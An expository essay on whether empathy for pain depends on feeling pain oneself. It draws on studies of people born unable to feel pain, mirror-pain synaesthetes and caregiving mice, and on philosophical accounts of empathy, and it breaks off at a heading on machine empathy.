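Volunteers who took a painkiller for an experiment had felt pain all their lives, and the drug wears off within hours. Some people, however, have felt almost no physical pain since birth. If people understand another's pain by reusing their own, someone like this should struggle to understand it when a car door closes on a stranger's finger. Other people report pain in their own bodies when they see someone hurt. If empathy works by sharing pain, they should be unusually good at it. Researchers can study these two groups to test whether a person must have felt pain to empathise with it, and whether feeling more of another's pain improves empathy.

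### Growing up without pain

The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy whose parents first noticed a problem when he was four months old and had severe teething sores. Later he lost teeth by gnawing on toys, bit off part of his tongue while barely whimpering, and did not scream at injections. After X-rays showed a skull fracture that nobody had known about, doctors diagnosed congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition in which injuries cause little or no pain.

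The boy had two mutations in *NTRK1*, a gene that pain-sensing nerve cells need in order to develop. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to a different gene, which encodes part of a sodium channel that helps these cells fire. Six people were affected, according to *Abstractions* (2006), a short *Nature* interview with Geoffrey Woods, the geneticist who led that work. They were otherwise healthy.

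The neurologist Nicolas Danziger led the two main studies of empathy in people with this condition. In *Empathie et douleur* (Danziger, 2013), he writes that his patients are insensitive to pain because thin nerve fibres outside the brain and spinal cord are missing or do not work. Their brains therefore receive few or no signals of injury, but the regions that normally respond to those signals can still respond to other things.

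### Judging other people's injuries

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared how patients who cannot feel pain and healthy volunteers judge other people's pain. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words and were about equally likely to see pain in a face. But when video clips showed an injury with no grimace or cry, the patients rated the pain lower than the volunteers did, varied more in their ratings and had weaker aversive reactions.

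The patients rated the described situations normally, so an unusual way of using rating scales is unlikely to explain their lower ratings of the clips. The clips showed accidents without the victim's reaction, so viewers had to estimate how much the blow would hurt, and the patients probably gave lower ratings because they had no memory of such pain. The other tasks probably didn't require that memory, because people can learn from others' warnings that burns hurt, and a pained face shows the sufferer's own reaction.

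The patients' judgements of pain, both from faces and from injuries, were closely related to how much emotional empathy they reported on a questionnaire, whereas the healthy volunteers' judgements were not. Danziger reports that the less empathic patients clearly underestimated other people's pain, while the highly empathic ones judged it correctly. He thinks empathy drives the patients to work out a feeling they have never had. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find it easy to judge others' pain may come to see themselves as empathic.

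Having felt pain does not make people accurate judges of other people's pain either. In a study Danziger cites, emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses about to treat them rated it at 4.2. Another study covered 738 people who saw a general practitioner about pain. In 37 per cent of cases, the doctor's estimate was more than 20 points below the patient's on a 100-point scale. Physiotherapists used to treating chronic pain markedly underestimated the pain in patients' faces, while relatives of people with chronic pain judged faces better than a comparison group did. All these observers had presumably felt pain themselves, so their errors must have had other causes, such as habit or doubt about the patient.

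Carrillo and colleagues suspected that rats must be hurt before they can respond to another's pain. Patients who cannot feel pain show that this is not true of people, who can also learn about pain from faces, conversation and warnings.

### A normal response in the insula and cingulate

If the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex replay an observer's own pain when someone else is hurt, they should respond less in people who have felt hardly any pain. Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this in 2009. They scanned 13 such patients and 13 healthy people with fMRI, according to *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. One experiment showed body parts in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door (*La capacité d'empathie active des circuits spécifiques*, Le Quotidien du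 Médecin), and the other showed pained faces. The researchers asked everyone to imagine how the person in the picture felt.

Both regions responded normally in the patients, so the prediction failed. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger recalls that the team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups". These patients have never felt the pain of a trapped finger, so their response to seeing one can hardly be a replay of their own past pain.

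Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the researchers think the activity may reflect how emotionally unpleasant it is to see someone in pain. The insula and mid-cingulate also respond to grief and social exclusion, which people who cannot feel pain can still experience. This agrees with the evidence from electrodes and pattern analysis.

In the healthy people, greater activity in the insula and mid-cingulate went with greater bodily arousal, but in the patients it did not. Jarrett takes this to mean that people who have felt pain react more physically to the pictures. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in two midline brain regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they saw injured limbs and the posterior cingulate cortex when they saw pained faces. The healthy people showed no such correlation. The questionnaire measured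 affective empathy, according to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians. Both midline regions help people take another's emotional perspective, and the researchers concluded that the patients rely on them to imagine a feeling they cannot recall.

Each group had only 13 people, which limits both conclusions. An experiment of this size reliably detects only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest reduction in the patients' insula response, though the response was clearly present. The midline findings are less secure. A correlation among 13 people must reach about 0.55 to pass the usual statistical threshold, and finding one in the patients but not in the healthy people is weak evidence that the groups differ.

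Science News reports that interference from nearby bone prevented the researchers from measuring the amygdala, where Danziger thinks a system for mirroring pain might still exist. Braboszcz and colleagues caution that a brain that develops without pain may process other people's pain by a different route, so the patients may not show how the same regions work in everyone else.

### What the patients have felt

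People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack the sensory component of pain and the particular unpleasantness that comes with an injury, but they still experience loss, fear, rejection and disgust, which are also unpleasant. Danziger suggested to Science News that they may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. A bereaved person who has never felt the pain of a crushed finger has still been in a state they badly wanted to end, which gives them some basis for imagining why an injured stranger is crying.

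Most people sometimes have to empathise with pain they have never felt. In the same article, the pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety studied this problem in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* by asking ordinary volunteers to empathise with patients who felt no pain from surgical procedures but did feel pain from a soft touch. The volunteers could not simply imagine the touch on their own skin, because it would not have hurt them, yet their insula and cingulate cortex responded to the patients' pain.

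People born without a limb have never felt pain in it. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a review of experiments in which such people saw someone else's corresponding limb being hurt. Their brains responded only in regions that the review links to emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. Gerrans takes this, along with the patients who cannot feel pain, as evidence that thinking about another person's experience can produce distress without any signal from the observer's own body.

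These cases rule out the claim that people must have felt physical pain to recognise it in others or be upset by it. They also show that lacking this experience is a disadvantage, at least when the sufferer gives no sign of pain and the observer is not especially empathic. They do not show that empathy needs no feeling at all. Showing that would require a person to whom nothing had ever felt bad, and these patients have had many other bad feelings.

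### Pain that does not bother the person

Pain asymbolia might seem a better test, because patients with it report pain but are not distressed by it. Gerrans quotes a 1988 report on six patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body and showed either no emotion or an inappropriate one. None reacted to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. The patients seemed unconcerned about this and could not learn to protect themselves. An older report by Schilder and Stengel describes a woman who hardly reacted when examiners pricked or pinched her and never tried to avoid it.

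Philosophers disagree about what such patients have lost, and their accounts have different implications for the patients' empathy. If the condition removes only the unpleasantness of pain, patients should know that a stranger's trapped finger hurts but share none of the distress, provided that sharing distress depends on that same unpleasantness. If Klein is right that they no longer care about their own bodies, they might still be upset by harm to someone else's. Gerrans proposes that damage to the posterior insula stops the brain from treating signals of injury as its own, so the signals never acquire emotional importance. On this account too, patients could still be distressed by another person's pain, because they learn of it through sight and hearing.

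Testing how such patients respond to other people's pain would therefore help to decide between the theories, but little is known about their responses. Gerrans discusses asymbolia and empathy for pain side by side but describes no experiment that connects them. The evidence on which brain region is responsible is also thin. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that the six patients' strokes often damaged areas next to the insula, and that nobody had replicated the finding. Their own patient had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides and was still emotionally aware of pain. So it would be risky to infer from damage to a region linked with empathy that patients with asymbolia lack it.

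### Feeling pain at the sight of it

Some people, at the opposite extreme, feel pain themselves when they see someone trap a finger. Researchers at the University of Sussex call them vicarious pain responders, and other researchers call the experience mirror-pain synaesthesia. In the Sussex questionnaire, people watch 16 short clips of injections and minor sports injuries and report whether they feel any pain in their own bodies, where it is and what it is like. Up to a quarter of people report some pain. Some of them feel it in the same place as the injured person and describe it in sensory words, while others feel it without a specific location and describe it in emotional words.

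These are self-reports, so researchers have looked for signs of the experience in the brain. In an experiment by Osborn and Derbyshire, summarised by the IASP, responders who saw images of injuries showed activity in both emotional and sensory regions associated with pain, while non-responders showed very little. Seeing someone else's injury may therefore produce something close to actual pain in a minority of people.

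The 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues is a more careful test because the volunteers and the experimenter appeared to receive the same shocks. They screened about 500 students and recruited 25 non-responders and 20 responders of each type. While setting the strength of the shocks, they asked volunteers to rate their own pain, the experimenter's pain and any pain they felt while watching her. Non-responders felt almost no pain while watching and tended to rate their own pain as worse than hers. Responders felt some pain and rated the two more equally. Their ratings were arguably more accurate, since the volunteers believed she was getting equivalent shocks. But responders could also give equal ratings because they assume the other person feels what they feel, which would mislead them whenever that person was more or less sensitive to pain than they were.

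Ordinary activation maps did not differ between the groups, although the researchers had predicted a difference and Osborn and Derbyshire had found one. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns of brain activity, to distinguish shocks to the volunteer from shocks to the experimenter. They used activity in the insula, the mid-cingulate and the somatosensory cortex, separately and together. The classifier did well in both groups but was less accurate in responders (*p* = 0.021), and this difference did not depend on the region. The researchers interpreted the lower accuracy as a sign of a weaker boundary between self and other.

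That reading is reasonable, but another result from the same data casts doubt on it. A second classifier performed at chance in every region when distinguishing trials in which the experimenter was in pain from trials in which she was not. If the scans don't detectably show whether she was in pain, it is hard to be sure that responders' brains were representing her pain more fully. A simpler explanation is that responders, who called weaker shocks very painful, probably received weaker ones in the scanner. Their brains may then have responded less to their own shocks, which would make those trials harder to distinguish from the experimenter's. The groups did not differ reliably in how well a classifier detected their own pain (*p* = 0.097), which counts against this explanation without excluding it.

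The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that responders are distinctive. The Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern trained on heat to the skin, responded to the sight of pain mainly in responders. This should not happen if responders merely describe their reactions more vividly. However, one of the paper's three sets of scans came from the same volunteers as the 2025 experiment, so the two papers are not independent.

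The 2024 paper also helps explain why the 2016 signature for observed pain worked poorly on new volunteers. The signature distinguished painful from harmless pictures only when people imagined the scenes happening to themselves, as the volunteers whose scans were used to develop it had done.

### Whether feeling more makes people better at empathy

People who feel the touch or pain they see are better at only some aspects of empathy. Responders report catching other people's emotions more easily, but they do not necessarily report deliberately taking other people's perspectives more often. *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which such people were better at recognising subtle facial expressions, but no better on tests of inferring what someone thinks or feels.

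More first-hand pain doesn't seem to bring more empathy either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy people. The injured group scored lower on a standard empathy questionnaire (55 against 68), including on its scales for perspective-taking and empathic concern. They were also slower to classify pictures of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds against 790). Those who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months reported less concern for others (a correlation of −0.62), but their pain in the past week made no reliable difference.

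One explanation is that people in constant pain treat others' pain as one more threat and turn their attention to themselves. But Galli and colleagues' study had no comparison group of people with spinal injuries but without pain, so the injury or its consequences might account for the low scores. An earlier study of people with spinal injuries, which did not take chronic pain into account, found that they reported more perspective-taking than healthy people. Galli and colleagues' result is therefore suggestive at best, and it does not support the idea that suffering makes people more empathic.

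Ioumpa and colleagues directly tested whether responders help more. Women watched a two-second film of another woman receiving a painful shock or a slap on the hand with a belt. The film was prerecorded, but they believed it was live. On each of 60 trials they received six credits and could give up any number of them. Each credit they gave up reduced the strength of the next shock or slap by one point on a ten-point scale. They then watched a second film showing the result. At the end they were paid a tenth of a euro for every credit they had kept.

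The 13 women who reported mirror-pain synaesthesia gave up an average of 3.32 credits per trial, compared with 1.94 for the 18 who reported none. Over the whole session, this was about €20 compared with €12, out of a possible €36. The women with synaesthesia also increased their donations more steeply as the other woman's pain increased. The researchers had expected a larger difference between the groups for the films of the slapped hand, because viewers should be more likely to feel the blow on their own hands, but the difference was about the same for the films of her face. Scores on the empathy questionnaire neither predicted donations nor clearly differed between the groups.

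Part of this difference may come from how the researchers formed the groups. They asked about mirror pain only at the end, so a woman who had just given a lot may have been readier to say that she feels others' pain. Seven of the women also came from a list of people who had taken part in an earlier study as synaesthetes. When the researchers regrouped the women using the Sussex questionnaire, the difference was smaller and only just reached significance on one-sided tests (*p* = 0.048 for faces and 0.036 for hands). All the participants were women.

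The scans give limited support to the idea that feeling the pain made the women generous. When the films showed the slapped hand, activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex tracked donations more closely in the women with synaesthesia than in the other women. Scores on the Neurologic Pain Signature were also higher on trials when women gave more, but equally so in both groups. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, magnetic stimulation that disturbed the somatosensory cortex changed how closely ordinary people matched their donations to the pain they saw. This is causal evidence that a sensory region helps people match their help to another person's need, but it does not show that they felt any pain.

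The women with synaesthesia may also simply be more generous. In another study, people with this kind of synaesthesia gave more money to a stranger in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Nobody in that game is in pain, so shared pain cannot explain the extra money. Ioumpa and colleagues suggest that having physically shared other people's sensations in the past might make people more willing to help in general, but personality or upbringing could have the same effect.

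The experiment also cannot distinguish empathic concern from personal distress. Every woman had to watch the second film, so a woman who felt pain while watching could spend the same credits to spare herself. Ioumpa and colleagues recommend that future studies separate these motives. One way would be to let participants skip the second film for free. Someone who mainly wanted to end her own discomfort could then look away, but someone who cared about the other woman would still have a reason to pay.

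## Whether empathy for pain is sensory, affective or cognitive

People who have never felt physical pain can still recognise it in others, and people who feel the pain they see are no better than others at inferring what someone thinks. Both findings make it tempting to regard empathy for pain as a form of thinking. So do the separate whole-brain signatures, because the one for observed pain drew partly on regions that people use to think about other minds. The resulting argument has three steps:

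1. Observed pain engages different brain circuits from first-hand pain.
2. Those circuits serve thinking about other people's minds.
3. Therefore, empathy for pain is cognitive and not sensory.

If the argument is sound, someone who sees a car door close on a stranger's finger understands the pain much as they might understand that the stranger has missed a bus, and their wince would play no part in that understanding.

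### How far the circuits differ

First-hand and observed pain have largely different whole-brain patterns, but the experiments that found this were poor at detecting anything the two might share. Zaki and colleagues add that researchers who found separate patterns usually asked volunteers how intense the pain was, which draws attention to its sensory component, while those who found overlap tended to ask how unpleasant it was. A brain signature trained on ratings of heat may mostly encode how strong a pain is at a particular place on the body.

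Zaki and colleagues suggest comparing observed pain with pain from a distended gut, which people cannot locate precisely. If the passer-by shares an unpleasantness with no location, that comparison is more likely to reveal it.

Averaging activity across a brain region can also hide a real overlap, as it does with mirror neurons. These cells, which researchers have recorded in monkeys and humans, fire both when an individual performs an action and when they see someone else perform it. According to Zaki and colleagues, about 10 per cent of neurons in the regions concerned do this, while about 90 per cent respond only to one's own actions. A region's average activity therefore differs greatly between performing and seeing an action, even though some of its cells respond to both. Pain could work the same way. We can safely assume that observed pain engages some circuits that first-hand pain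 does not, but the two may still share others.

### What else drives the regions

Calling these circuits "circuits for thinking about minds" is another reverse inference, because each region responds to many other things.

| Region | What else drives it | What its activity can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior insula | Loud tones, flashes, hard sums, uncertainty, other bodily feelings | Something stands out for the observer or stirs them | That the observer shares the pain |
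| Amygdala | Threats, faces, new or ambiguous events, some pleasant things | Something matters emotionally to the observer | Which emotion it is, or whether the observer feels it |
| Temporoparietal junction | Unexpected events, other people's beliefs, conflict between one's own viewpoint and another's | The observer's attention or viewpoint has shifted | Whether the observer is inferring the other's state or keeping it apart from their own |
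| Medial prefrontal cortex | Thinking about oneself, judging what things are worth, controlling emotion | The observer is evaluating something or thinking about someone | Whether a feeling accompanies the thought |

The amygdala is the hardest of the four to fit into a purely cognitive account. It was among the most reliable contributors to the 2016 signature for observed pain, and researchers connect it with threat and stress far more than with reasoning about beliefs. *Neurological mechanisms of empathy for distress* (Zhao, Chen and Meng, 2025) describes a study by Arioli and colleagues that related empathy to the volume of grey matter in different brain regions. The study found robust correlates for emotional empathy but not for cognitive empathy. Personal distress correlated with volume in the insula and amygdala, and empathic concern with volume in the medial precuneus and inferior parietal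 cortex.

The volume of a brain region cannot show what the region does when someone sees another person in pain. But concern is an emotion, and here it was associated with the volume of parietal regions that few people would call emotional. So a region's usual classification is a poor guide to whether a response is a feeling or a thought.

The temporoparietal junction helps people work out what another person thinks or feels, such as that the stranger is embarrassed. It also helps them keep their own state apart from the other person's, so that the passer-by knows the jolt of unpleasantness concerns the stranger's finger. In *Enhancing Social Ability by Stimulating Right Temporoparietal Junction*, Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues (2012) separated these two functions by passing a weak electric current through the scalp above the region. The current made volunteers better at resisting the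 urge to copy someone's finger movements and at taking another person's visual viewpoint, both of which require keeping two perspectives apart. It did not affect their performance when they attributed mental states to themselves or others.

A passer-by can infer a stranger's pain without feeling anything, but distinguishing the stranger's state from their own is useful only if they feel something too. Because the temporoparietal junction is involved in both processes, we would expect activity there whether the passer-by shares the stranger's distress or only reasons about it.

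The experiment on empathy for patients who felt pain from a soft touch but not from a needle shows that prefrontal activity can be just as ambiguous. Lamm and colleagues showed 23 volunteers photographs of a needle or a cotton swab touching a hand, and told them whether the hand belonged to one of these patients or to someone with ordinary sensations. No region was more active when a swab hurt a patient than when a needle hurt an ordinary person, even at a lenient statistical threshold. The researchers had expected empathy for an unfamiliar kind of pain to require extra work from regions that serve perspective-taking and self-control.

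The extra activity appeared when a needle entered the hand of a patient who could not feel it. The volunteers knew that this patient was in no pain, yet they rated the needle as more painful than a harmless touch to an ordinary person. They also took slightly longer to answer (1.37 seconds against 1.22) and reported more personal distress. The anterior insula and cingulate were more active, as were the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and a right frontal region that helps people suppress habitual responses. The researchers had also predicted activity in the right temporoparietal junction but did not list it among the areas they found. In this experiment, the medial prefrontal cortex was most active when people had a feeling that they needed to discount, so someone who saw only that part of the scan might conclude that they were reasoning without emotion.

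### Why "not sensory" does not mean "cognitive"

Empathy could still be affective even if the argument's premises were true and observed pain used none of the circuits that encode the place and kind of a first-hand pain. Pity, dread and sorrow are feelings too, though they differ from pain and presumably have different brain patterns. If the passer-by is sorry for the stranger, the passer-by's scan should differ from that of a person with a trapped finger and from that of a person doing a logic puzzle.

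The argument also conflates how people learn of another's pain with the state this produces in them. Someone who reads in a letter that a friend has broken a leg infers the pain from words, which is a cognitive process, but may still respond affectively, by crying. In a separate run, Lamm and colleagues asked their volunteers only to look for oddities in the photographs, such as a needle with a missing tip. The needles then produced no detectable activity in the regions associated with pain. Thinking about the patient seems to have been part of what produced the emotional response, although these photographs also appeared for less than a second.

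Feeling and judging also seemed to separate within a single experiment, in which Braunstein and colleagues gave volunteers naltrexone with no placebo painkiller for it to counteract. The volunteers found another person's shocks less unpleasant, but their estimates of how much the shocks hurt barely changed. It therefore makes little sense to choose just one of the three labels for empathy for pain. Recognising pain can be wholly cognitive, while sharing it is affective, however the observer learns of it. The sensory component contributes most clearly when the injury is visible, and even then much of the response may be the body's defence against a threat.

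### Must an empathiser feel something similar?

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith held that we cannot learn what another person feels through our senses, even if our own brother is on the rack. We can only do so by imagining what we would feel in his place. Smith also noticed that people draw back their own arm or leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's.

Adam Smith thought that people share rather little of a sufferer's bodily pain: "We sympathize with the fear, though not with the agony". He observed that toothache gets little sympathy although it is very painful, while a dangerous illness gets a great deal even if it causes little pain. He also noted that we pity the dead, who feel nothing. In his account, imagination produces a real feeling in the observer, which need not match the sufferer's.

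Simulation theory holds that people understand other minds through imagination. Its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, argued in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that we create a copy of another person's state in ourselves and then attribute it to them. The rival view is that we apply general knowledge about how people work, much as we apply knowledge about cars. Goldman relied partly on patients who, after brain damage, no longer experienced disgust or fear normally and also had trouble recognising that same emotion in faces. If recognition depended only on general knowledge, people who no longer experienced an emotion normally should still be able to recognise it.

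Pain doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because people born unable to feel it have trouble recognising it mainly when the victim shows no reaction. Simulation may therefore help when there are few other cues, but it may not be the only way to recognise pain.

De Vignemont and Jacob (2012) give the most detailed account of pain in particular, in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*. They borrow from simulation theory the idea that a mental system can run "off-line". When we picture a face with our eyes shut, the visual system takes its input from memory instead of the eyes. Similarly, they argue, we can run our pain system without an injury. We usually do this without deciding to, but it isn't a reflex. They compare it to tapping a foot to music, which a person can do without meaning to and can stop on request. That would explain why the response varies with attention and with the observer's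 attitude to the sufferer.

De Vignemont and Jacob distinguish three responses to another person's pain by the conditions each has to meet. In their example, an infant is screaming after a vaccination. His six-year-old sister tenses as if the needle were about to enter her own shoulder. His mother is pained by his pain. The nurse feels sorry for him without feeling anything like his pain.

| Response | Feels something | Feeling resembles the infant's | Infant's pain causes the feeling | Knows the infant is in pain | Cares about the infant's feelings |
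|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind reading (someone who only works out that he is in pain) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Contagion (the sister) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Sympathy (the nurse) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empathy (the mother) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They also require that the shared feeling itself make the person aware that the other's state is causing it. Otherwise, a person could meet the conditions for empathy by accident. Suppose someone catches a friend's anxiety without knowing where it came from, and a third person then mentions that the friend is anxious. That is not empathy, because the shared feeling did nothing to reveal the friend's state.

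De Vignemont and Jacob think that the sister imagines the sensory component of pain, in her own shoulder, while the mother imagines only the affective component. The mother's experience is a bodily feeling with no particular location, like hunger. They base the sensory claim on experiments by Avenanti and colleagues, in which seeing a needle enter someone's hand made the matching muscle in the observer's own hand less excitable. The effect grew with the pain's apparent intensity but was unrelated to how empathic the observers were. It also did not change when observers concentrated on how unpleasant the needle was for the hand's owner. De Vignemont and Jacob base the affective claim on scans of people who saw only a cue or a pained face.

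Michael and Fardo, in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*, doubt that the evidence supports this division. They see no clear reason why empathy should exclude the sensory component. If imagining a sting in one's own shoulder is too self-centred to count as empathy, they argue, then imagining one's own distress should be too. They attribute the lack of sensory activity in the cue experiments to the injury being out of sight. They also cite a study in which infants who responded to another person's injury at eight months by touching the same part of their own body were more likely to help someone in pain at sixteen months. Contagion need not be sensory, since people also catch plainly affective states such as fear and sadness from one another, and Michael and Fardo know of no evidence that pain caught this way is mainly sensory.

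De Vignemont and Jacob also describe how the mother's brain might tell whose pain it is. Michael and Fardo take them to mean that activity in the affective component leads the brain to expect activity in the sensory component, and that when none arrives, the mother concludes that the pain is someone else's. But she has just seen the needle go into her son, so she doesn't need to infer this. De Vignemont and Jacob could answer that empathy gives her a different way of being aware of something she already believes, but that would make the inference redundant.

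Michael and Fardo raise the most important objection to the argument from brain circuits. The regions in the so-called pain matrix may respond to anything salient, as the recordings of tones and flashes suggest. The scans would then fit another view of empathy, which they attribute to the philosophers Peter Goldie and Shaun Gallagher. On that view, the empathiser shares the object of the other person's experience but not the feeling. The closing door is salient both to the stranger and to the passer-by who takes the stranger's perspective. The later placebo experiments give some support to affective sharing, since reducing people's own pain also reduced the unpleasantness they felt at someone else's. A shared object alone would not obviously predict that, unless the placebo painkiller also made the shocks less noticeable.

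Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, rejects altogether the requirement that the empathiser's feeling be similar to the other person's. If my friend is afraid and I feel sad for him, de Vignemont and Jacob would call this sympathy. If he is sad instead, our feelings match, so it seems to become empathy, though my attitude to him is the same. And if someone's anger frightens me, this seems to count in their scheme only as mind reading, like working out that a person who asks for aspirin has a headache.

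Zahavi's alternative draws on the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the first-person point of view. He argues that we can often perceive another's pain in their behaviour. Finding painkillers by someone's bed lets us infer that they have been in pain, but there is no more direct way to know that someone is in pain than to see them writhing. We don't feel the pain as they do, and if we did, it would be our pain, not theirs. Zahavi answers the objection that a person might be faking by saying that direct perception can still be mistaken.

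This account fits the evidence from people who cannot feel pain, since they judge others' pain well when they can see the sufferer's reaction. It doesn't apply to experiments in which a coloured arrow signals the shock, because volunteers cannot perceive pain in an arrow. Zahavi accepts that some understanding of others is indirect, so this limits his account but doesn't refute it.

Part of the dispute is about what "empathy" means. Zahavi uses the word for the basic recognition of another's experience, while de Vignemont and Jacob reserve it for a narrower state that includes sharing and caring. *Direct perception and simulation* argues that de Vignemont and Jacob's account is compatible with direct perception. Someone may see at once that a child is hurt and then come to feel something like the hurt. But whether empathy requires that feeling is still a substantive question. Harrelson (2020),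 in *Intention and empathy*, argues that theories requiring the empathiser's feeling to match the other person's fail for important cases, including empathy with members of other groups. Smith's example of pity for the dead also counts against a general requirement, since the dead have no feelings for ours to resemble.

### Sharing pain and caring about it

De Vignemont and Jacob make caring a condition of empathy because people respond less to the pain of those they dislike. In one of Singer's experiments, men showed less activity in the affective regions when the person in pain had treated them unfairly. This shows that attitudes can increase or reduce sharing, but not that caring is part of sharing. Including caring in the definition of empathy settles by definition a question that experiments could answer. De Vignemont and Jacob themselves doubt that empathy is either necessary or sufficient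 for helping, and suggest that the nurse might do her job less well if she shared the infant's pain.

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, may recognise another person's pain without caring about it. In a 2003 study by Richell and colleagues, psychopathic offenders were no worse than other offenders at judging what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes. Other studies have found that people with psychopathic traits recognise fear less well. But many can still tell what another person feels accurately enough to exploit it.

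Meffert and colleagues (2013), in a study cited by Zaki and colleagues, scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched films of hands touching in painful, affectionate or rejecting ways. The offenders had weaker brain responses to others' pain, but telling them to empathise greatly reduced the difference between the groups. They seemed able to produce the response but did not do so spontaneously. The scans cannot show whether they cared any more about the people in the films when they produced it.

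Concern can also vary separately from distress in people without any disorder. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) had 44 women watch another woman, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks. They then offered the women the chance to take her place. To raise concern for Elaine, they led some of the women to believe that her interests and values were like their own. Half the women could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the other half would have to watch all ten.

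| Women who took Elaine's place | Elaine seemed unlike them | Elaine seemed like them |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave early | 18% | 91% |
| They had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

The women who thought Elaine unlike them tended to help only when they had to stay, as expected if they were acting from personal distress, while those who thought her similar mostly helped whether or not they had to stay. However, each condition had only 11 women. Similarity may also do more than raise concern. Critics have suggested that it makes the other person feel like part of oneself, so that helping her is partly helping oneself.

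Lamm and colleagues found a similar difference in their volunteers' ratings of 14 emotions, from which they calculated separate scores for concern and distress. Both scores depended on whether the patient was in pain, but only distress also rose when a needle entered the hand of a patient who could not feel it, because the volunteers themselves disliked needles.

### How distress turns into care in mice

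Distress and care may still be connected, and animal experiments can trace how. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected the main pain-causing substance in bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not easily groom. A familiar cagemate then groomed the injured mouse and licked the injection site. Adding a local anaesthetic to the injection reduced this care, so the cagemate was responding to the pain, not just the injection.

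When a transparent divider kept the mice from touching, the cagemate had more corticosterone, a stress hormone, in its blood. A drug that blocks an early step in the stress response reduced the care. Taking on some of the other's stress therefore seems to help prompt the care. Mice bred without a receptor for the hormone vasopressin did not match the other's stress, groomed and licked less, and avoided a distressed cagemate in a choice test, although their general sociability and sensitivity to pain were normal.

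The receptor sits on neurons in the central amygdala. When these neurons were activated with light, mice approached and groomed a cagemate even if it was uninjured, but they licked its neck only if it was in pain. So caregiving can start without another's distress if something else activates the circuit. A mouse that fully matched another's stress but still didn't help would be clearer evidence that sharing distress is separate from caring, but removing the receptor reduced both.

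Fadok (2026) argues in the commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* that shared distress leads to helping only if the brain connects it to motivation and action. An animal or person might fail to help because they don't detect the distress, don't share it, don't turn it into action, or don't find helping rewarding. These failures can look the same to an observer. Fadok also cautions against equating grooming in mice with human empathy, and notes that most of the mechanistic experiments used only males.

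The mice that gave more care ended with lower stress hormone levels, as did the mice they cared for. A mouse that grooms its companion may therefore be relieving its own distress, and the mice, unlike the women Batson studied, had no easy way to leave. The experiments are evidence about how distress can lead to care, but they don't show concern for the other's welfare. Care may also have roots outside the response to pain. UCLA Health reports that a mouse study in *Nature* found brain circuitry linking the care of young with the comforting of distressed companions.

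### Bloom's case against affective sharing

If people can care about others without sharing their feelings, sharing may be a bad basis for deciding whom to help, as the psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016). He objects to feeling what others feel, but not to understanding people or wanting them to be well. He compares affective sharing to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually someone close by or similar to ourselves, and neglects everyone else. It is also insensitive to numbers, because a hundred injured strangers do not hurt us a hundred times as much as one.

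Bloom's best-known example is an experiment in which Batson and colleagues told volunteers about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Volunteers who had imagined her feelings were more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children who might have needed the treatment more. Brain scans also support the claim that empathy is biased. Zaki and colleagues note that responses to pain are stronger when the sufferer belongs to the observer's own group. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", in which people are motivated by concern for others but use reasoning to decide where to direct it.

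Jamil Zaki, who co-wrote *The Anatomy of Suffering*, has replied that people seek out or avoid empathy for their own reasons, such as the burden of helping, rather than feeling it as a fixed reflex. He argues that its biases therefore partly reflect what people want. The evidence that attention, instructions and training change the response supports him. In one study that he and his colleagues cite, empathy training changed activity in the anterior insula and cingulate, and the changes correlated with increases in self-reported empathy.

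This is a good answer to the claim that empathy must favour people like ourselves. It is a weaker answer to the point about numbers, because someone who learns to feel for strangers still cannot feel the pain of a thousand of them. Bloom's argument depends on concern arising reliably without shared distress. De Vignemont and Jacob's example of the nurse suggests that it can, but mice gave less care when Geng and colleagues blocked their stress response.

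## Machines that express empathy, with and without a pain signal

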